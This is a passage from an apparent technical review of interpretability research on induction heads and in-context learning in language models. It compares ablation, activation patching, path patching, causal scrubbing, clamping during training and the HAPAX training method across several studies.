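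Blocking attention only at the final colon avoids disrupting the model's processing of the examples, but it can still give later layers unusual inputs. The other problem is that a head may have several uses, and the dispute over few-shot learning is largely about one of them.

### The dispute over few-shot learning

Crosbie and Shutova found that removing the top induction heads hurts performance much more than removing random heads. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, by Yin and Steinhardt, concludes that few-shot accuracy depends mainly on function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task, rather than on induction heads.

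To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt average a head's output over ordinary prompts for a task. They then shuffle the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer shows what the task is, and insert the average $\bar a$ in place of the head's output $a$. The head's score is the gain in the probability of the right answer $y$:

$$S_{FV} = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

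where $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt and $f$ the model's output. A head scores high if its average output can tell the model which task to do. The average mixes many prompts, so it can't contain the answer to this particular one.

The two studies differ in almost every choice that could affect the comparison:

| | Crosbie and Shutova | Yin and Steinhardt |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B | 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters |
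| Tasks | Letter and word patterns, plus seven ordinary classification tasks | 19 natural-language tasks |
| Heads removed | Top 1 and 3 percent by induction score | 1 to 20 percent by induction or function-vector score |
| Substitute output | Mean over unrelated sentences, or zero | Mean over the task data, with zero and another head's output as checks |
| Function-vector heads | Not separated | Top 2 percent spared in one version |
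| Lookup blocked separately | Yes, in the pattern tasks | No |

When Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest induction scores, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads, but less than when they removed function-vector heads. They then repeated the test but spared any head in the top 2 percent for function-vector score. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads now lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy a lot.

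Yin and Steinhardt give three reasons why earlier work had pointed to induction heads, and two of them can't explain Crosbie and Shutova's results. One is that Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, Yin and Steinhardt also found that induction heads matter more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters. But Crosbie and Shutova measured few-shot accuracy. The other is that earlier studies often used small models, in which the two kinds of head matter about equally. Crosbie and Shutova's models are larger than any of the twelve that Yin and Steinhardt studied.

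The remaining reason is that some heads act as both induction heads and function-vector heads, so removing induction heads also removes task information. This is plausible but can't account for everything. In the seven models where the top 2 percent of each kind don't overlap, sparing the function-vector heads doesn't change an experiment that removes the top 1 or 2 percent of induction heads. In the other five, the overlap amounts to only one to three heads out of 20 in a model with 1,024 heads. Sparing the shared heads can matter a lot only if they are very important or the experiment removes many more heads. Yin and Steinhardt say the overlap grows as they remove more heads.

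Differences between the tasks probably explain more of the disagreement. In the letter and word tasks, the answer is always a label that already appears in the prompt and has no meaning outside the prompt, so looking up earlier labels is an obvious way to find it. Yin and Steinhardt say the right answer in their tasks does not appear in the prompt. There, the model can use the examples to work out the task and then answer from what it learned in training, which leaves little for an induction head to copy.

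The models may differ too. Llama-2-7B, the only Llama model among the twelve, had very low function-vector scores, which Yin and Steinhardt suggest may be due to its architecture. Llama-3-8B may therefore not divide work between its heads in the same way as the Pythia models, which made up seven of the twelve.

Sparing the heads that do both jobs can also mislead, because it attributes their whole effect to the function vector when some of it may come from the lookup. A pattern-specific knockout in those heads could separate the two effects if it leaves the task information intact. It may not, because a function-vector head may build its summary by attending to the same labels that the knockout blocks.

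To check whether the knockout also removes task information, a researcher can average each head's output over normal prompts with the knockout applied, insert that average into prompts with shuffled answers, and recompute the function-vector score. If the score stays high, the task information survived, and a fall in few-shot accuracy is better evidence for the lookup. If the score collapses, the knockout has removed both the lookup and the task information.

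The training history of the Pythia models also suggests that the two kinds of head are related. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads began with high induction scores that later fell, but the heads that ended training as induction heads had low function-vector scores throughout. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction helps models develop the more effective function-vector mechanism. Alternatively, the heads whose induction scores fell may still do induction alongside other work, which would spread out their attention and lower those scores. Yin and Steinhardt think this is less likely, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores also does great damage. Models trained without copying offer a more direct test of whether few-shot learning needs induction to develop.

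### Serial recall

Induction heads have a more obvious role when the task is to repeat a list in order. Bajaj and colleagues' list-repetition results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct support this, although removing whole heads doesn't isolate the lookup.

In the base version of the model, whether removing induction heads had a clear effect depended on the task. In the test with 500 words and one repeated word, removing the 100 heads with the highest induction scores lowered the probability of the expected next word only from 0.00103 to 0.00092. The model was hardly using the lookup in that test, so the ablation had almost nothing to remove. When the model had to repeat short lists after seeing worked examples, removing 100 such heads lowered the probability of the correct next letter from 1.00 to 0.10. A researcher who ran only the first test might have wrongly concluded that the heads did nothing.

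Removing 100 random heads in the first test raised the probability about ninefold, to 0.00934. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that some heads with low induction scores oppose the lookup in the intact model. If so, this opposition could also hide a working mechanism, though even the raised probability was below 1 percent.

The second test also shows that removing more heads doesn't always give clearer results. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, removing 50 induction heads lowered the probability from 0.97 to 0.00, while removing 50 random heads left it at 1.00. With 100 heads removed, the probability was 0.25 for induction heads and 0.00 for random ones. Removing 100 heads of either kind broke the model's ability to do the task, so that comparison can't be used to test for induction.

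Bajaj and colleagues also removed induction heads only from the upper or lower half of the layers. This reduced the preference for the next word less than removing the same total number of heads chosen from all layers. They conclude that the heads form a distributed circuit, which would fit with heads at different depths compensating for each other's removal. But choosing the same number of heads from half the layers means including some with lower induction scores, so the smaller effect could also come from removing weaker heads.

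### Did the model recover on word tasks?

*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, by Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, used versions of Crosbie and Shutova's five binary tasks in Llama-3.1-8B. They suggest that the model can recover from losing some induction heads when a pattern depends on the meaning of words. The separate results for each label give a different picture. With ten examples, the changes in recall (the share of each kind of input that the model labels correctly) were, in percentage points:

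| Task | With pattern, top 1% removed | Without pattern, top 1% removed | With pattern, top 3% removed | Without pattern, top 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | −2.5 | −44.4 | −76.7 | +14.5 |
| Recursion | +0.1 | −46.5 | −77.1 | +18.7 |
| Centre-embedding | +5.2 | −38.1 | −75.4 | +37.9 |
| WordSeq 2 | −1.2 | −22.9 | −63.2 | +18.3 |

In WordSeq 1, removing the top 3 percent lowered recall by 53.1 points on inputs with the pattern and raised it by 3.2 points on the others.

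The supposed recovery occurred only on word pairs without the pattern. Recall on pairs with the pattern still fell by 53 to 63 points, so the model didn't recover its ability to recognize them. The gains on the other pairs could have come from the model answering "Bar" more often.

When the number of heads removed rose from about ten to about 31, the model's errors also shifted from inputs without a pattern to inputs with one. In Repetition, the average over both kinds of input fell by 23 points with the smaller group removed and 31 with the larger, which on its own would look like a steady decline. The paper states that the collapse on patterned inputs begins when three heads are removed, but the drops it quotes match those in its table for 3 percent of heads, and its conclusion also gives 3 percent.

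In some of these errors, the model may have produced neither label. Doan and colleagues took the model's first token as its answer and counted anything other than "Foo" or "Bar" as wrong. They report that removing heads sometimes led to broken output. Crosbie and Shutova compared only the possible labels. A replication should record how often the model gives "Foo", "Bar" or something else after each edit.

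Doan and colleagues also removed induction heads together with 250 "repetition neurons", which are most active when the model generates repetitive text. With ten examples, removing the heads alone lowered recall on patterned inputs by 50 to 77 percent, and removing the neurons alone by 40 to 68 percent. Removing both lowered it by more than 90 percent in three of the five tasks. They infer that induction heads detect the pattern and then activate the neurons. If the neurons received useful information only from induction heads, and all of those heads had been removed, removing the neurons as well would do no further damage. The extra loss suggests that the neurons also receive useful information from elsewhere, or that other induction heads were still working.

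## Other tests of the same mechanism

A knockout shows whether a trained model needs certain lookups. It doesn't show whether a lookup is enough to change the answer, how the head found the right position, or whether a model could have learned the task without the lookup. Researchers have other tests for these questions but have run most of them on models much smaller than Llama-3-8B.

### Inserting activations from another prompt

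In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves an activation, and inserts it while the model processes a second prompt. If the model's answer shifts toward the one that fits the first prompt, the inserted activation was enough to cause the change. Feucht and colleagues used this method to search for copying heads, inserting head outputs from one run into another.

For an induction head, the researcher can insert either the attention weights or the output. In the worked prompt, "grape shark: Foo / couch soldier: Bar / fig panda:", the right answer is "Foo". Consider two source prompts for which it is "Bar": one replaces "fig panda" with "stool nurse", and the other keeps "fig panda" but swaps the labels. A head that looks up the label of the most similar example would give these results:

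| Source prompt | Where the head attends at the final colon | Effect of inserting its attention weights | Effect of inserting its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| New query | Position 9, "Bar" | Favors "Bar" | Favors "Bar" |
| Swapped labels | Position 4, now "Bar" | None, because position 4 holds "Foo" in the original | Favors "Bar" |

The head attends to the same position in the original prompt and the prompt with swapped labels, so only its output differs. If inserting the attention weights from the swapped prompt changed the answer, the head's attention would have to depend on the labels, which simple induction would not explain.

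Inserted attention weights come from a normal run and already sum to 1, so the softmax doesn't raise the weights on the remaining tokens as it does after a knockout. The answer may not change if the rest of the network strongly favors "Foo", so the logit difference is worth checking too.

The source prompt, which supplies the replacement activations, determines what a patching test measures. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", which it usually completes with another number. When they added random noise to the input of one head, the probability of a numerical completion fell from 88.1 to 82.5 percent. When they instead replaced the head's activations with those from a prompt containing a different number, the probability was 88.0 percent. They suspect that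 this head helps the model recognize that the token is a number, and that noise disrupts this recognition while a different number preserves it. In an induction test, a source prompt that differs only in its labels likewise preserves the signal that the answer should be a label.

### Tracing the route to the head

A patched attention pattern can show that attending to "Foo" is enough to favor "Foo", but not how the head came to attend there. Path patching traces the route by changing what one component receives from another. Wang and colleagues describe the procedure in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), their study of the "Mary and John" task:

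1. Run the model on the original prompt and on an altered one, and save the head outputs.
2. Run the original prompt again with one head, the sender, set to its output on the altered prompt. Freeze the other heads at their original outputs, let the MLPs and normalization layers recompute, and record what the receiving component would now compute.
3. Run the original prompt once more, insert the recorded activation at the receiver, and let the later layers respond. The change in the logit difference measures the importance of the route.

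Freezing the other heads keeps the altered information from reaching the receiver through them. In "vintage cars ... vintage", the sender could be the previous-token head at "cars", and the receiver could be the induction head's key at the same token. The altered prompt would replace the first "vintage" with an unrelated word. If this route matters, the new key no longer matches the query from the second "vintage", and "cars" becomes less probable. A knockout can't distinguish this route from others that end in the same edge.

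Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method from one route to a whole hypothesis, which lists the paths that matter. They give those paths the real text and all the others an unrelated text. Two paths often share a component, so they treat the network as if each path had its own copy of everything along it. Let $L$ be the normal loss on a token, $L_H$ the loss when only the listed paths through the induction heads receive the real text, and $L_0$ the loss when none of the paths through those heads do. The proportion explained is

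$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|L_H - L|}{\mathbb{E}\,|L_0 - L|}$$

A score of 100 percent means the loss stays the same on every token. A score of 0 means the hypothesis does no better than assuming the induction heads don't matter.

### How much the simple circuit explains

Causal scrubbing is a more general version of this test. The researcher replaces every activation that should be irrelevant under the hypothesis with one from another input, and can also swap relevant activations between inputs that should be equivalent under it. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform about as well as before.

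Researchers have applied both methods to what appears to be the same model, which has two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. It has one clear previous-token head in the first layer and two induction heads in the second. The simple hypothesis is the circuit described at the beginning, in which the query comes from the current token's embedding, the key from the previous-token head, and the value from the embedding of the token to be copied.

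In the scrubbing experiment, giving the induction heads unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. A hypothesis scores by how much of this 0.053 increase it avoids. The simple account scored 90 percent for the value alone, 79 percent for the key and 51 percent for the query, but only 35 percent for all three together. The additions below raised the combined scores, in percent:

| What the hypothesis includes | Causal scrubbing | Path patching |
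|---|---|---|
| The simple circuit | 35 | 28.2 |
| The first layer's usual processing of the same tokens as well | 62 | 48.6 |
| The last three tokens as well, for queries and keys | 76 | 55.2 |
| The three-token version, plus heads that attend to copies of the current token and exceptions in the previous-token head | 89 | not tested |
| The three-token version, plus the copied token's own effect on one head's key | not tested | 73.5 |

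The largest gain came from the first layer's ordinary processing. Many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token, so the residual stream at each token contains both the token's embedding and a transformed version of it. The induction heads seem to have learned to read the two together. The three-token version matters because matching "repairs vintage" is better evidence of a repeat than matching "vintage" alone.

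The exceptions are more specific. The previous-token head sometimes skips over an apostrophe, for example, so "ve" in "I've" attends to "I".

The last row reflects a second function of one induction head. The head also does what Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call parroting, which means it attends to earlier tokens that tend to recur, such as names, regardless of what came before them. The three-token hypothesis left 24 percent of the baseline discrepancy unexplained on tokens where induction helps, but 54 percent on tokens where copying anything from earlier in the text helps.

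The two columns are not directly comparable. Scrubbing compared average losses after tokens chosen because induction tends to help there. In those averages, a token that became easier to predict could offset one that became harder. Path patching counted the absolute change at every token, which prevents such cancellation, so its lower scores don't mean its explanation was worse.

A head that matches three tokens instead of one still attends to the token after the match, so the usual knockout rule blocks its lookup. Parroting often uses other attention edges, which the knockout leaves open but whole-head ablation removes. The two methods can therefore produce different performance drops even if the induction lookup works exactly as described. When the parroted token also follows a match, the knockout blocks parroting as well, which can make induction look more important than it is.

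A high score doesn't show that a hypothesis is complete either. Suppose five identical heads decide the answer by majority vote. A hypothesis that lists any three of them scores 100 percent, even though it omits two that do the same thing. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore say that their measure tests only whether a set of paths is sufficient on the chosen texts.

### Holding parts of the circuit fixed during training

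The tests so far examine trained models. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, intervened during the training of models with two attention layers and no MLPs. Their task resembles a small version of the "Foo" and "Bar" tasks. Each sequence contains two images of characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again, whose label the model has to give. The labels are assigned at random in each sequence, so the model can't memorize them.

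The model first learned to guess between the two labels in the sequence, which gave 50 percent accuracy. The loss then dropped suddenly as induction heads formed, and accuracy rose to 99.99 percent. The model also handled characters and label pairs that were not in its training data.

Removing one head from the second layer afterwards usually had almost no effect. Removing the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point, yet that head could reach 98 percent accuracy with the other seven switched off, about the same as the other seven reached without it. Singh and colleagues therefore warn against relying only on knockouts, by which they mean removing whole heads.

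They then trained the model from scratch eight times, each time with a different second-layer head active and the other heads in that layer switched off. All eight runs learned the task, but more slowly than the full model, so the extra heads seem to speed up learning without being necessary for it. The first layer also had redundant heads. Three of them supplied previous-token information, and each could support at least one of the strongest induction heads on its own.

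To find out why the heads appear so suddenly, Singh and colleagues used clamping, which fixes chosen activations at every step of training. The rest of the network then learns as if that part of the circuit already worked. A toy model shows the idea. Suppose training has to find three vectors whose products match a target:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j,k}\big(a_i^* b_j^* c_k^* - a_i b_j c_k\big)^2$$

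While $b$ and $c$ are close to zero, changing $a$ hardly affects the loss, so all three learn slowly at first. Once they have grown a little, each speeds up the others' learning, and the loss falls abruptly. If $b$ and $c$ are fixed at their final values, $a$ learns along a smooth curve. If a part still learns in a sudden jump when the others are fixed, it probably contains smaller parts that depend on each other.

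When Singh and colleagues clamped only the previous-token attention pattern, the jump changed little. Clamping everything the first layer does shortened the jump from about 200,000 training iterations to 75,000. When they clamped the whole matching process, the model learned to copy along a smooth curve. When they instead clamped the first layer and the copying, the model learned to match queries with keys along a nearly smooth curve. They conclude that previous-token information, matching and copying have to develop together.

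Using more characters also slowed only the learning of matching, while using more labels slowed only the learning of copying. Knocking out attention in the finished model can't separate the two, because blocking an edge stops the head from copying along it, however well the head matched.

### Training without credit for copying

Singh and colleagues' task can only be solved by looking up a label. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, asked whether in-context learning can develop in an ordinary language model that has little reason to copy. (An earlier version was called *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, and the project page lists the current one for the main conference of EMNLP 2026.)

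Their method, HAPAX, leaves out of the training loss every token that completes a repeated pair:

$$\mathcal{M} = \{\,j : (t_{i-1}, t_i) = (t_{j-1}, t_j)\ \text{for some}\ i < j\,\}$$

In "She collects vintage cars and repairs vintage cars", the second "cars" doesn't count toward the loss because "vintage cars" has already appeared, but the second "vintage" does because "repairs vintage" is new. The model still reads every token, but it isn't trained to predict those that complete a repeated pair.

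Şahin and colleagues trained two models with 1 billion parameters on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with HAPAX, which left out 31.7 percent of the tokens. They also trained a stricter version that left out pairs of similar tokens, such as "National" with and without a leading space. It left out 52.5 percent of the tokens, including many that had little to do with copying. By the end of training, accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66 percent lower with HAPAX than with normal training, and 89 percent lower with the stricter version.

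The reduced training signal doesn't explain the loss of copying. A control model received no training signal from the same number of tokens, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, it repeated random sequences with 93.5 percent accuracy, compared with 93.7 percent for the normal model and 13.3 percent for HAPAX.

Şahin and colleagues then tested 34 tasks that require an answer from outside the prompt, such as naming a country's capital, with five examples each. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so an example may contain the right one by chance. They therefore repeated the tests with examples that never did. Some of the accuracies, in percent, were:

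| Task | Normal | HAPAX | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 34 tasks | 20.6 | 19.5 | 10.9 |
| The same, right answer absent from the examples | 15.1 | 22.1 | 12.8 |
| Sentiment | 64.6 | 17.4 | 0.0 |
| Sentiment, right answer absent | 2.7 | 36.8 | 0.0 |
| Choosing the first of five listed words | 95.6 | 17.1 | 27.0 |

The HAPAX model did better than the normally trained model on 13 of the 22 tasks where the difference was statistically significant, and on 26 of 28 when the examples excluded the right answer. Both models learned these tasks at about the same point in training. On tasks where the model has to copy its answer from the prompt, the HAPAX model did worse in all but one of the significant comparisons.

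The sentiment results show that copying helps when the examples may include the right label, where the normal model is far more accurate than the HAPAX model. When the examples contain only the wrong label, the normal model is almost always wrong, as one would expect if it copies a label from the examples. The HAPAX model is wrong less often in this case.

HAPAX weakened induction without eliminating it. In the normal model, 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point in training, compared with one in the HAPAX model. Of the ten highest-scoring heads in the HAPAX model, six made the token they attended to less probable, compared with two in the normal model. This is direct evidence that a head can match prefixes without copying.

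Some of the remaining matching may come from the model's random initialization. Şahin and colleagues inserted the output of a layer with previous-token heads from a partly trained model into the untrained one. The highest prefix-matching score in later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The increase is small, but the heads whose scores rose were among the strongest prefix matchers after normal training.

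HAPAX also shows that Olsson and colleagues' measure of in-context learning, which compares predictions at the 50th and 500th tokens, mostly tracks copying. In the normal model, this measure jumped when induction appeared. With HAPAX, it got worse over training. But when Şahin and colleagues counted only positions where copying couldn't supply the right token, the jump disappeared and the two models didn't differ significantly.

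### Blocking the pattern during training

Before settling on HAPAX, Şahin and colleagues tried a method closer to a knockout, adding a term to the training loss that penalized attention to the induction pattern. When they computed the penalty only on random sequences, the model avoided the pattern there but kept using it in natural text. When they computed it on the training text, prefix-matching scores fell everywhere, but the model learned to repeat random tokens anyway.

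The model had learned to attend one position further along. For example, after "vintage cars and", a head at the next "vintage" would attend to "and" instead of "cars". A previous-token head could already have written information about "cars" at that position, so the later head would not need to attend to "cars" itself. Resetting heads whose scores passed 0.3 didn't work either. In a model with 160 million parameters, it produced about three times as many heads with scores above 0.25 as normal training did.

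A trained model can't adapt to a knockout in this way because its parameters are fixed, but it may already contain heads that use the neighboring position. These heads would have low prefix-matching scores, so the usual rule would leave their edges open. If a knockout has little effect on a copying task, also blocking attention to the next position is a way to check for such heads that takes little extra work.

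### The same question or a different one?

Both methods hurt performance on tasks in which the answer is in the prompt. Crosbie and Shutova's knockout damaged the prediction of arbitrary labels, and HAPAX damaged verbatim copying and ordinary sentiment labeling. The results also fit Yin and Steinhardt's finding that function-vector heads matter more for tasks in which the answer is not in the prompt. These heads still formed under HAPAX, and removing them still hurt performance on those tasks.

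The results seem to conflict over whether in-context learning as a whole depends on induction. Crosbie and Shutova call induction heads essential, while HAPAX models learn many tasks from examples despite having few strong induction heads. The results can both hold because a knockout removes a lookup from a model that has already learned to use it, whereas HAPAX changes what the model learns in the first place. Suppose one model labels word pairs by induction, another has learned a different method, and both reach 90 percent accuracy. A knockout might lower only the first model's accuracy, to 60 percent. That drop would be evidence that the first model relies on induction, but not that every model must.

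Şahin and colleagues found a difference of this kind in their own models. Removing the two strongest previous-token heads brought the normal model's accuracy close to zero, while the HAPAX models lost accuracy more gradually. This shows that models with similar abilities can depend on the same kind of head to very different degrees. It doesn't prove that the normal model relied more on induction, because previous-token heads also do other things, such as joining the parts of a word.

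Each of the eight heads in Singh and colleagues' experiments was individually dispensable, but every model they trained still needed the induction mechanism to find the matching character and copy its label. Their results therefore don't show that the task can be learned without induction.

The main HAPAX comparison uses only one training run per method, though two further runs on different hardware and a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends. Average accuracy on the 34 tasks was only about 20 percent, and neither model could do some of them at all. These models are much smaller than Llama-3-8B, so the results don't establish how a larger model handles the same tasks.

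Researchers could connect the two lines of evidence by running the pattern-specific knockout on the normal and HAPAX models, which Şahin and colleagues have published. They would use tasks whose answers aren't in the prompt. If the knockout reduced only the normal model's performance, induction would be one way to do those tasks, but training could replace it with another. If it reduced neither model's performance, the normal model probably never needed the blocked lookups for those tasks, unless backup heads made up for their loss. If it reduced both about equally, the few weak induction heads left in the HAPAX model could be contributing more than expected from their induction scores.
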